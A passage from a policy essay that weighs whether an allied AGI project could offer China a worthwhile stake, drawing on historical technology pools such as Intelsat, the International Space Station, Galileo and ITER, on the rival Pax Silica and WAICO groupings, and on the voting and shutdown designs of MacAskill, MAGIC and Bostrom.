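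Belfield's plan does not fit that description well. It calls for security good enough to resist determined state adversaries. If the members achieved this, China would find it harder to follow the project's progress or disrupt it by cyberattack. China might then turn to more violent means, and a single large cluster would be an obvious target. The Cairo Review warns of attacks on data centres and of Chinese action against Taiwan, whose factories make the most advanced AI chips. Mere suspicion that the other side was close to AGI could prompt either.

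Current Affairs objected that Amodei's "entente", an earlier name for the coalition, could divide the world into two armed blocs, as the alliances before the First World War did. Sebastian Mallaby suggested in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* that a somewhat stronger China might even be stabilizing, since the only country to use atomic bombs did so when no other country had them. That is a single case from the end of a world war, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

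In Belfield's account, a rival that cannot win the race can accept American dominance, reach an agreement, or threaten escalating coercion. Belfield thinks including allies makes an agreement more likely. An American president would find it hard to plan a surprise attack in secret if several governments and companies had to go along with it. The partnership would also produce records of its training runs and risk assessments, and could show edited versions to China. Each cluster would cost so much that a member could not easily hide another of similar size.

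These measures might reduce China's fear of a sudden attack, but they would do less about its fear of falling permanently behind. China could be certain that the project was peaceful today and still expect to be powerless against it in ten years. The allies would also be a weak check if Washington kept the final decision, which Belfield expects it to do.

Anthropic relies more on strength. In its favourable scenario for 2028, an overwhelming American advantage deters aggression. That could be true once the advantage existed, but until then the prospect of facing it would give China a reason to act while it still could. The faster the members expected to pull ahead, the stronger that reason would be.

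### Will and consent

A rival's entry depends on four things: whether it wants to join, whether the members would admit it, how well it could do outside, and whether the offer is credible. These can be compared with China's two earlier applications.

| | NSG, 2004 | MTCR, 2004 | Allied AGI consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did or would China want to enter? | Yes, once it could keep its contract with Pakistan | Yes, after refusing an offer in 1998 | It would want the technology but might refuse the terms |
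| Did or would the members agree? | Yes | No | No under Belfield's plan, and only on demanding terms under Amodei's |
| What could China get outside? | Foreign reactors, from countries that were already members | Its own rockets, but no launches of American satellites | Models a few months behind, with far fewer chips to run them |
| Could China rely on what membership offered? | Largely, since the rules protected existing contracts | Doubtful, because technology transfers needed separate American approval | Doubtful, because the members would share only after taking the lead |

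The consortium most resembles the MTCR. China wanted to join that regime in 2004, but some members feared that membership would improve its missiles. The same worry would be much stronger in an AGI project, where the technology is the whole point of joining. The fifth premise is therefore wrong that losing status and voice would end a rival's incentive to join. A rival would want the pooled technology more, and the first obstacle is the members' refusal to share it.

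Even if the members changed their minds, China might not be willing to join. An invitation to an AGI consortium today could fail much as the American missile offer of 1998 did, because China would give up a programme close to the frontier for access that another government controlled.

The members' consent could also change, since it depends on how much they fear sharing the technology compared with an accident in a race or an attack on their data centres. If they came to fear an accident or attack more, they would value China's restraint more and have a reason to offer China something substantial in return.

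## Rivals left outside earlier technology pools, and China's response to Pax Silica

Governments have pooled technology before while a rival remained outside. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat, the satellite network founded in 1964. China never got a place on the International Space Station, and it lost its role in Galileo, Europe's navigation system, after paying to take part. Each time the rival built its own system, but it had started work before it knew it would be outside, so exclusion was at most part of the reason.

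The closest current case is Pax Silica, a US-led group focused on the AI supply chain. China has since set up its own AI organization, but it proposed the idea before Pax Silica existed. Neither group pools frontier models. For each case, it helps to know what the members pooled, whether the rival wanted to join, whether the members were willing to admit it, and what the rival did next.

### Intelsat and Intersputnik

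In August 1964 eleven countries agreed to build and run one global network of communications satellites. They pooled money and satellite capacity, but not rocket technology. A member's votes depended on its share of the investment, which depended on how much international telephone traffic it expected to have.

The American company Comsat, which also managed the network, started with a 61 percent share. Later members could take up to a combined 17 percent, which would shrink existing members' shares proportionally, so Comsat would still hold at least 0.83 × 61, or about 50.6 percent. Important decisions needed votes worth at least 12.5 percentage points more than Comsat's share, so Comsat could block any of them but needed some allied support to pass one.

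The Soviet Union was free to join Intelsat, which was open to any member of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. In August 1967, President Johnson publicly urged Moscow to join. Moscow objected to the weighted votes and to American control. It had little international telephone traffic, so it would have had a very small vote even though it had launched the first satellite.

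In 1968 the Soviet Union and its allies presented a draft for a rival organization, Intersputnik, in which every member would have one vote whatever it paid. Nine countries founded it in November 1971. Moscow could build on its own Molniya communications satellites, which had been flying since 1965.

Intelsat's members had meanwhile renegotiated their rules. Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes on the board, each government had one vote in a separate assembly, and Comsat had to hand over management within a few years. Competition from Intersputnik may have helped bring about these changes, but the Europeans had wanted changes like them since 1964 and had accepted the first agreement only as an interim one.

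China joined Intelsat in 1977, before it had diplomatic relations with the United States. It could not have joined before 1972, because Taiwan held China's seat in the ITU until then. China's vote still depended on its use of the network, which was much of what Moscow had objected to. Moscow joined only in 1991, the year the Soviet Union dissolved. One likely reason China joined sooner is that it did not launch its own communications satellite until 1984, so it had more to lose by staying out.

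Moscow could also use Intelsat without joining it. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to modernize the hotline between their leaders, they planned one satellite circuit through Intelsat and another through the Soviet Molniya system.

Even some members of Intelsat disliked depending on its leader. France and West Germany needed a rocket for their Symphonie satellite, and Washington would launch it only for experimental use, so that it could not compete with Intelsat. That condition strengthened the French case for a European rocket, and in 1973 European governments approved the one that became Ariane. ("Designs that give a rival a stake in the project" considers Intelsat as a model for AGI.)

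### The International Space Station

The partners in the International Space Station pool modules, launches and crew time, and each may use the station roughly in proportion to what it provides. In October 2007 Li Xueyong, a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, said China hoped to become the seventeenth partner. Analysts had already linked that hope to China's application to join the Missile Technology Control Regime.

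The partners in the International Space Station disagreed about whether to admit China. Jean-Jacques Dordain, then head of the European Space Agency, said in 2010 that he would support bringing China in. The American government was divided. Presidents Obama and Hu promised in November 2009 to discuss human spaceflight, and NASA's administrator visited China the following autumn. Then in April 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China. The ban is known as the Wolf Amendment after Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who objected to Chinese espionage and human rights abuses. It does not mention the station, but NASA is the leading partner there, and it is hard to see how China could have joined without working with it.

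In September 1992, before even Russia had been invited to join the international space station, Chinese leaders approved a three-stage plan to build their own. China launched a small test laboratory, Tiangong-1, five months after the ban, too soon to have built it in response, and finished a permanent three-module station in late 2022. The ban removed the alternative of joining the international station and may have strengthened support for the plan.

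China, the excluded rival, now hosts a smaller pool of its own by offering other countries places on its space station. In 2019, China and the UN's space office chose nine experiments involving 17 countries, and in February 2025 China agreed to train Pakistani astronauts.

Russia's very different path into the space station directly connected a capability pool with a restraint regime. In 1992 Washington imposed sanctions over a Russian contract to sell India rocket engines and the technology to make them. In July 1993 Moscow agreed to withhold the production technology. That September it promised to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines and signed a statement on joint work in space. NASA was to pay Russia $400 million, largely for work on Russia's Mir station. In December the partners invited Russia to join the new station.

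The Americans had practical reasons too. Russia had more experience of long stays in orbit than any other country, and officials hoped that paid work would keep Russian engineers from helping countries such as Iran.

The bargain only partly worked. Later in the 1990s, American officials accused Russian organizations of aiding Iran's missile programme, and in 2000 Congress restricted NASA's payments to Russia for the station unless the president certified that Moscow was working to prevent such aid. A place in a pool can secure some restraint, but Russia in 1993 was short of money, wanted good relations with Washington, and was in a much weaker position than China is today.

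### Galileo and BeiDou

The European Union wanted its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, so that it would not depend on GPS, which the American military runs. In October 2003 it signed a cooperation agreement with China, which promised €200 million. The agreement covered civil uses and gave China no access to the encrypted signal that Europe reserves for governments. A Chinese organization joined the body managing Galileo's development the following year.

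The Union closed that body at the end of 2006 and moved its work to an agency in which China had no seat. After plans for private financing collapsed in 2007, the Union decided to pay for the satellites from its own budget and no longer needed outside investors. By then China had committed only about €70 million, mostly for work by Chinese companies and institutes. American officials had also pressed the Europeans about possible military uses, and European governments had become warier of sharing the technology.

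China kept developing BeiDou, a navigation system it had begun in 1994. The first two satellites went up in 2000 and served China and the surrounding region. The first satellite of a more ambitious generation followed in April 2007. BeiDou covered the Asia-Pacific by 2012 and the whole world by 2020.

An ITU deadline explains the date of the 2007 launch better than China's break with Europe does, although the launch came just after China lost its seat in Galileo. China had applied to the ITU for the frequencies in April 2000, three years before the Galileo agreement, and had seven years to start using them or lose its claim. It met the deadline with very little time to spare. The break may still have made Chinese leaders more willing to pay for a global system.

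The partnership may have helped China as well. Its engineers reportedly bought Swiss atomic clocks, the most delicate part of a navigation satellite, for early BeiDou satellites. China could also cause problems for its former partner because its signals overlapped with Galileo's encrypted one, so neither side could jam the other's signal in a war without interfering with its own. The two argued over the overlap for years.

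### Why ITER could include rivals

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. It grew out of a meeting between Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985, and its members are now China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The European Union pays five-elevenths of the construction cost, and the other six members pay one-eleventh each.

Under the 2006 agreement, ITER members license the inventions they make for the project to one another free of charge for publicly funded fusion research. China pays about 9 percent of the cost and, like every other member, may use all the project's results.

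China wanted to join the ITER fusion project, and the members had reason to admit it because the United States had left in the late 1990s and Europe, Japan and Russia needed partners to share the cost. China and the United States both entered the talks in 2003. China then helped choose the site, backing the French location while the United States backed a Japanese one.

Sharing fusion research with rivals through ITER was easier than sharing AGI research would be, because a member that helped a rival learn faster gave up only a small advantage in a distant market. Governments had declassified most of their research on magnetic confinement fusion by 1958, and the reactor has little military use. Any commercial payoff was also far away. Under the schedule that ITER's managers announced in 2024, the reactor will not run on its full fuel mixture until 2039.

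Members contribute mostly parts made by their own industries rather than money, and no single country makes a complete reactor, which helps hold the project together. Russia remained a member after invading Ukraine in 2022, and it sent a large magnet that November. Expelling it would have meant finding someone else to make its parts.

ITER's members didn't have to stop their own fusion work at home, either. China runs its own experimental reactors and is building more. Members share knowledge without limiting how it is used. That is tolerable for fusion research, but it would greatly worry the members of an AGI project.

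### When the rivals started on their own

| Pool and rival | Did the rival want in? | Would the members have it? | When did its own programme begin? | What did it do next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, Soviet Union | Not on those terms | Yes | Early 1960s | Helped found Intersputnik in 1971; Moscow joined Intelsat in 1991 |
| Intelsat, China | Yes | Yes | Its first communications satellite flew in 1984 | Joined in 1977 |
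| Space station, China | Yes, by 2007 | Europe's agency head was willing, but Congress was not | 1992 | Finished its own station in 2022 |
| Galileo, China | Yes | For civil uses, and only until 2006 | 1994 | Extended BeiDou to the whole world by 2020 |
| ITER, China | Yes | Yes | Before it joined | Stayed in and kept building reactors at home |

A large state often wants its own system whatever its neighbours do, especially if its armed forces will use it, so a rival system does not always show that exclusion backfired. A state that builds its own system may also still want to join the shared one. China asked for a place on the International Space Station fifteen years after deciding to build its own station, and it paid to enter Galileo when it already had navigation satellites in orbit.

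This counts against the argument's fifth premise, that a pool leaves a rival with no incentive to join. In four of the five rows the rival wanted in, and in the other it objected to its vote. The members' consent varied more, and they were most open where the shared technology had little military use and most guarded where it had a lot. That is a bad sign for a Chinese place in an AGI project. The pattern is only suggestive, because there are few cases and nearly all of them are in space.

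A rival may also catch up faster in software, which would reduce its need to join a pool. China took thirty years to get from a plan to a finished space station, whereas its best open AI models are months behind the American ones.

### What Pax Silica members share

Washington launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of AI models, chips and critical minerals. The founding declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, commits the signatories to "mutual prosperity, technological progress, and economic security". India joined later.

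Reports of Pax Silica's membership differ slightly. In late June 2026, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* named 21 members, including the European Union, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Britain, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counted 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan after that month's summit. A larger group of 35 signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, and its signatories are easy to confuse with Pax Silica's members.

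Pax Silica members can take part in shared investments in AI projects, and the framework encourages joint projects and coordinated export controls, according to *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). None of this is binding. The reported terms don't give members a share in a frontier model or a common computing cluster. Bean lists other complaints, including that the group is unfocused and leaves out Canada and Mexico, but still thinks well of its prospects.

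Ten members went further on 15 November 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reported that they agreed that infrastructure and sensitive technology need protecting. The infrastructure includes ports, power networks and data systems. The technology includes materials, know-how and manufacturing capacity that "hostile actors" might steal or acquire.

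The signatories also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security. But the declaration creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like duties, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), and each government will have to decide on any real measures later.

In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that follows federal agencies, could not establish how much of this Congress had provided or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). Even the full sum would be far less than Belfield expects a single leading computing cluster to cost.

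Pax Silica is only a partial capability pool. Its members may make one another's supplies more secure and cheaper to finance, but companies still build the models. It is also partly a restraint regime, because its members coordinate export controls and refuse to supply China. China is a supplier too, with near-monopolies in some critical minerals, and stands to lose business if members find other sources.

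There is no sign that China has asked to join Pax Silica, and little sign that the members would want it to, because reducing their dependence on China is a large part of the purpose. Bureaucracy Times notes, however, that the San Francisco text does not mention China.

When Pax Silica began, a State Department spokesperson said it was "not about isolating others" but about working with partners who want to stay competitive, LatestLY reported. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs it, has been blunter. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, he presented the grouping as part of winning an AI race, said opponents were using dependency "as a leash", and wanted American-led systems to become "the global default".

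China argues that the race itself is the problem. After the San Francisco Declaration, its foreign ministry repeated that AI is a common asset of humanity and that nobody should form exclusive blocs around it. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, added that cutting China out would raise costs for everyone and deprive other countries' companies of a large market. It also maintained that American export controls had helped Chinese chipmakers. The controls may have helped them, but Huawei's output is still far below Nvidia's.

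The same editorial promised that China would neither shut its doors nor "surrender control over critical technologies" to others. The second promise fits poorly with any plan that would have China depend on a cluster in the United States.

### China's own organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, among them China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan. According to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, WAICO aims to promote cooperation and global governance and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

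By mid-August it had 38 members, according to a South China Morning Post figure cited in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc links the organization to a principle that China calls digital sovereignty. In a paper for a UN meeting in July, China argued that every country has the right to choose its own path in digital technology. The principle would appeal to governments that do not want conditions attached to their AI, such as the kind of conditions on repression that Amodei proposes.

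Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping called the organization a response to the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and said that every nation needed a seat at the table. Kazakhstan's president praised China's leadership. WAICO thus gives China some of the status and voice that the supplier regimes once offered, but China founded it and did not have to apply.

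It is much less clear what members receive. The reported aims include no shared models, chips or computing cluster. At the conference where WAICO was launched, China offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and said it would help 30 countries adopt Mazu, an AI system for weather warnings. *聚焦创新、治理、普惠 《关于促进亚太地区人工智能发展的声明》发布* (母, 2026), a Chinese state television report, described both as China's offers and did not tie them to WAICO. In any case, they would go to countries outside the AI frontier.

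China's most capable open models are already available to anyone, so a country does not need to join WAICO to get them. China does not appear to be using access to its models to attract members.

WAICO only superficially resembles the second association that excluded firms form in Bloch's model, because those firms pool something that lowers their costs, while WAICO's members have so far combined mostly principles and diplomatic support.

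### The letter telling partners to choose

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI opportunity statement. Stanciuc described the draft as telling them they could not take part in both the American and the Chinese frameworks, though it does not name China. The draft includes the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Reuters could not establish when Washington would send the letter or whether the wording would change, and the department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked" documents.

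Kazakhstan was the reason for the alarm. It joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, and in August it was the only country known to belong to both. Its large reserves of minerals used in advanced chips give both sides a reason to keep it.

Intelsat was more lenient. Its permanent agreement let members take part in separate satellite systems if they first consulted the others about technical compatibility and significant economic harm to the shared network. Washington could accept this because Intelsat had far more members and traffic than Intersputnik. An ultimatum also carries a risk for the club that issues it. If WAICO demands little of its members and Pax Silica's benefits are uncertain, some governments may prefer to keep their ties with both and see whether anyone enforces the choice.

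The Science and Technology Daily editorial cited a September report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which found many middle powers "joining everything" in the debate over AI rules. That finding covers more groups than these two, so it does not show that many countries have followed Kazakhstan.

### The Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, four days after the San Francisco Declaration, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting. Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump opposed global rules that might stifle AI but said its harmful elements needed careful management. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's account of the meeting also reports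 that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it describes no specific safety mechanism.

Putin joined Xi and Trump for a three-way summit. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) listed UN reform, energy security, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risk reduction among the subjects of their joint declaration, but did not list AI.

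The wider APEC meeting produced more text. AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) reported that Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat chairing APEC's senior officials, claimed an "important consensus" on AI two days before the summit. The leaders then adopted a statement on digital technology and jobs, announced in Xinhua's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026).

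An earlier APEC text is a better guide to what both powers can accept. At a forum in Chengdu in July, the member economies, which include the United States and China, encouraged one another to support open-source models with strong safeguards, welcomed market-oriented policies, and agreed to hold a policy dialogue on AI. The text, which the Cyberspace Administration of China published as *APEC人工智能高级别论坛关于促进亚太地区人工智能发展的声明* (2026), contains no request that members give up a training run or share a model.

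### Did Pax Silica cause WAICO?

The simplest version of this claim, that China proposed WAICO in response to Pax Silica, cannot be right because the proposal came first. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization in July 2025, and Xi repeated the proposal at the APEC meeting in South Korea on 1 November, as GDN Online reported. Pax Silica began in December.

China may still have been responding to earlier American policy. Washington imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China in October 2022 and tightened them on 17 October 2023. The next day, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, the set of principles from which WAICO grew. The timing suggests a link, but Xi was speaking at a long-planned forum, and officials would have needed more than a day to write the document. Even without export controls, a country that wanted influence over AI rules would have had reasons to found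 such an organization.

Pax Silica could have made China hurry or made other governments more willing to sign, but a year between a proposal and a founding agreement is not obviously fast. The nine countries that joined after the launch did so within about a month, most of them before the draft letter became public, so the letter cannot explain most of the growth in membership.

The clearest reaction on record came from Washington, which was alarmed when Kazakhstan joined WAICO. The State Department drafted its letter in response. If each side now responds to the other's recruiting, both groups could become more exclusive than they were at the start, and it would be harder for a country to propose bringing China into a joint project.

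None of this tests the fifth premise very well. As far as is known, nobody offered China a place in Pax Silica, and a place would not have come with a frontier model. The episode does show that China already has somewhere else to seek status and voice. An AGI consortium that offered China only status and voice would be offering less than the supplier regimes did in 2004, when China had no comparable organization of its own.

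## Designs that give a rival a stake in the project

Several plans would keep a single AGI project but offer outsiders a share of its profits, products or decisions. They challenge the argument's fifth premise, that the incentive to join is gone. On paper, they would give China money and some use of the technology. But they would give it little say in decisions, and most of their safeguards protect America's allies rather than countries that join later.

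### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed plan comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, in a January 2026 note from Forethought. The plan takes its name and weighted voting from the satellite consortium. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry.

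Taiwan is at least as essential, but MacAskill leaves it off the list of founders to make Chinese participation more likely. A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests that Taiwan could invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the World Trade Organization. It might pay less for its shares in return for providing chip factories.

| Who holds the equity | Percent |
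|---|---|
| United States | 52 |
| The eight other founders together | 15 |
| Countries in good standing | 10 |
| Later members and private investors, who buy in stages | 23 |

Members would receive profits in proportion to their investment and could buy the most advanced chips. China might value the chips more than the profits. In return, members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 arithmetic operations. They would also have to accept checks to confirm that the model could do little to automate AI research.

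The draft treaty invites China to join after the founders, alongside the European Union, Chinese Taipei and companies worth more than $1 trillion. China would rank below New Zealand, so it would gain less status than it did from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Joining could also be expensive, because MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and 23 percent of a project that size would cost at least $230 billion.

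### What 23 percent of the votes could do

Votes are allocated in proportion to equity. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These include when to release a model, what limits to put on the AI's behaviour, and whether to amend the treaty.

The founders hold 67 percent of the votes, just over the two-thirds they need, so if they agree they can pass anything without a later member. Even if China bought the whole 23 percent and won over every country in good standing, the opposition would have 33 percent and could not block them.

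With such a thin margin, however, the founders have to be nearly unanimous. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 percent equally, each has just under 1.9 percent. If one of them dissents, the remaining founders have about 65 percent and need votes from elsewhere. China could supply those votes, or it could join the dissenter and the countries in good standing to block the decision. A large stake would give China some influence when the allies disagreed, but they would probably be most united on the questions that worried China most, such as how to treat China.

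Even this influence depends on whether the 10 percent for countries in good standing carries votes, which the plan leaves unclear. If it doesn't, a major decision needs 60 of the 90 points of voting equity, and the United States and any five other founders would have 61.4. Every major proposal would then pass or fail according to whether it had the support of such a group, so China could spend $230 billion on shares without ever changing a result.

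Companies can buy shares but cannot vote. If the two-thirds rule counts only voting shares, each share a company buys increases the weight of the remaining votes.

| Who buys the 23 percent | US votes | All founders' votes | Votes China buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, and good-standing shares vote | 52% | 67% | 23% |
| China, and good-standing shares do not vote | 57.8% | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| China and companies buy half each, and good-standing shares vote | 58.8% | 75.7% | 13% |
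| Companies buy it all, and good-standing shares vote | 67.5% | 87% | 0% |

In the last case, the United States has two-thirds of the votes by itself. It reaches that level once companies hold 22 of the 23 points, or 12 if good-standing shares do not vote either. If the rule instead requires two-thirds of all equity, a company's share works like a vote against every proposal, and the founders' 67 percent is still just enough to pass one.

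The requirement for six founders then becomes the only limit on Washington. It appears in the main text of MacAskill's note but not in the draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under the draft, the United States and China could together outvote all the allies if China held 23 percent of the votes. This would give China real influence, at least while Washington wanted its support, but the allies would have good reason to insist on adding the six-founder requirement to the treaty.

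The core idea of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is to give other countries meaningful influence over relatively few decisions, while the United States runs the project from day to day. A companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), expresses reluctance to give authoritarian countries much formal power.

China might accept a weak vote, as it did in Intelsat, but here it would give up independent control of an advanced AI programme. The founders would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. China might win a larger role in those talks, but by then it would have gone years without competing to build advanced AI.

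### Payment without membership

A country would not have to join to benefit. It would be in good standing if it could show that it had not tried to train a model above the threshold without permission, and if it had not launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. It would then receive:

- a share of the profits, from the 10 percent of equity set aside for such countries
- paid access to some of the project's models over a network, and the right to trade in AI products
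- a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a fair share of newly valuable resources

Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

Good standing resembles adherence to a supplier regime, except that it brings benefits. The members could offer China those benefits in return for restraint, without giving it a seat or model weights.

The profit share would do little for a country as large as China. Half of the 10 percent is divided equally among countries and half is divided by population. If about 195 countries qualified, China would get roughly 0.9 percent of the profits. For every $1 trillion the project earned, that would be about $9 billion, or $6 per person, while a country of one million people would get about $260 per person. China's share would also fall just short of the 1 percent of investment required for a board seat, even if free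 shares counted as investment.

For China, then, the value of good standing lies mostly in access and trade, which the members could take away. Whether a country is in good standing is a major decision, so the wording of the vote matters. If China keeps its standing until the members vote to remove it, four founders can protect it by refusing to remove it. If the members have to vote to confirm its standing, the United States can withhold it on its own. Washington and Beijing already accuse each other of hacking, so grounds for a challenge would be easy to find.

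China could also object that the offer fails in the situation China fears most. *AGI and World Government* explains how the first AGI project might become a world government in practice. The project would decide what its AI obeyed, and if the AI improved very quickly, whoever controlled it might be able to disarm every other country. If China expected this, a small dividend or a promise about sovereignty would not reassure it much.

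Forethought recommends offering outsiders large benefits and credible reassurances, because frightened outsiders might steal the model, cut corners on safety or attack data centres. But as these reactions come to seem more likely, China will want more say in the project and the founders will be less willing to give it.

MacAskill's case for paying a rival is that a temporary monopoly would let the members slow down at dangerous moments, and that even a few months' pause could be very valuable. If China's restraint helped secure that time, 10 percent of the profits might be a fair price.

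### Switches and divided weights

MacAskill also worries that the United States might seize the project once it had AGI. His design would therefore put half of the computing power in other founders' territory and give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, which nobody could unlock unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

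Shamir's Secret Sharing can divide the key to a model's weights among the project's founders. It hides the key in a curve that any six points determine, and each founder holds one point. Any six founders can combine their points to recover the key, but five learn nothing about it. The method protects stored weights better than weights in use, because a working model has to be decrypted at least inside the chips that run it. A government that controlled those chips might be able to extract the weights.

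China would have no switch, no part of the weights and no data centre on its soil. If Washington seized the project, China would have to hope that the allies would act, and for China's benefit as well as their own. MacAskill concedes that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for" even allies holding the switches. A milder version would let each founder destroy only the chips it owned.

The members' strongest objection is that admitting a rival would help it catch up. The plan addresses this well for the model weights. Intelsat gave its members technical information, but Forethought, discussing it as a precedent, suggests that an AGI project could share less, giving its founders only encrypted pieces of the weights. A later member could use the models but not copy them.

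Chips are harder to deal with because China could buy large numbers of them as a member, then leave and use them for its own training runs. Inspections might reveal that it was preparing to do this, but they would not make it return the chips. The founders could instead sell it computing time in their own data centres, but China would then depend on them even more.

MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since first drafting the plan, partly because he now thinks companies are more likely to solve the problem of controlling AI, since it is in their commercial interest. He has also lowered his estimate of how far AI research could speed itself up without more hardware. Both changes make a monopoly less urgent, and so reduce the need to offer China something in return for its restraint.

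### The Multinational AGI Consortium

An earlier plan would give China a much larger role. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed one secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would stop all other training above a suggested threshold of 10^24 operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's. The United States and China could lead the project together, with an early commitment that every other nation could take part.

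Members would share the benefits equitably, starting with scientific advances such as new medicines. General-purpose systems would follow only if the facility could show they were safe. Countries that did not sign would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them.

MAGIC gives its members a reason to want China inside, whereas a newcomer to the three-supplier pool reduces the existing members' profits. MAGIC's members would have stopped their own training outside the project, so China could overtake them if it stayed outside the ban. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the moratorium works better as more countries join. Sharing a medical discovery with one more country also takes almost nothing from the existing members, although a member that cared about relative gains would still take its rival's gain into account.

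The members' main worry would be espionage, because researchers from rival states would work at a facility that held the world's most dangerous models. Hausenloy and colleagues propose background checks, isolation from the internet and a neutral location such as Singapore. They would also allow broad participation in the moratorium but much narrower participation in the research.

That answer creates a problem for China, which might shut down its own advanced projects and then find that few of its scientists could enter the facility. Hausenloy and colleagues expect countries to join anyway for the economic benefits and greater safety. This is persuasive for a country with no advanced AI programme, but less so for China, which has one of the two strongest in the world.

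If China were a founder, it could negotiate guaranteed research posts and votes before giving anything up. MAGIC sets no voting rule, so it offers influence only in general terms. Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside, although they suggest starting with national moratoria in the United States and a small group of other countries. If China were not in that group, the main rules might be settled before it joined.

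### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more ordinary AI companies, probably American, sell shares around the world, while governments set safety rules and promise not to seize the companies. Rival governments and their citizens could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country.

A country's share of the profits could be much larger than its share of the votes. In Bostrom's example, shares carry one, ten or a thousand votes, and only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy the shares with more votes. Suppose a company has 900 shares with one vote each, 90 with ten and 10 with a thousand, for 11,800 votes in all. A country with 200 of the one-vote shares would own 20 percent of the company but have only 1.7 percent of the votes. If it held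 a fifth of each class instead, it would also have 20 percent of the votes.

Owning shares in an American AI company could weaken China's motive to race it to AGI. Suppose the first company to build AGI earns 100, and China gets the whole sum if that company is Chinese. If China owned 20 percent of the American company, it would get 20 even if it lost, so winning would add only 80 instead of 100. American taxes would reduce the 20, which Bostrom gives as one reason other countries might prefer an Intelsat-style project. The example also covers only money, and China may care more about military power.

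Bostrom accepts that shareholding is "certainly not enough" to make rivals give up their own projects, and says only that it might reduce their urgency or scale. A host government could still refuse to export the technology, so China might receive dividends from a company whose best models it could not use. Bostrom replies that rivals would have even more reason to race against a purely American government project or a privately held company. That supports the plan over those alternatives but does not show that China would give up its own projects.

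China might also prefer a project run by governments, which could seem more legitimate than a foreign company. Bostrom suggests that if circumstances changed enough for China to close its projects in favour of a joint one, it might also close them in favour of an American company. That could happen if the American lead were so large that competing looked futile and dangerous, but China would then have very little bargaining power.

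*Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) collects other objections, including doubts that even the American government could credibly promise not to nationalize an AI company. Bostrom answers that strong demand for American bonds shows investors trust the United States to honour its financial commitments. Bonds are a weak comparison, because a government could gain much more by seizing the first AGI than by defaulting on an ordinary debt.

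Bostrom also suggests some stronger protection. A company could put data centres in several countries, and foreign governments could share control of a shutdown system. With nine countries, for example, the data centres might run only while at least four countries sent regular signed messages. Any six could shut them down by staying silent, but no country could do it alone. China could therefore share control without having a veto, which one of MacAskill's switches would give it.

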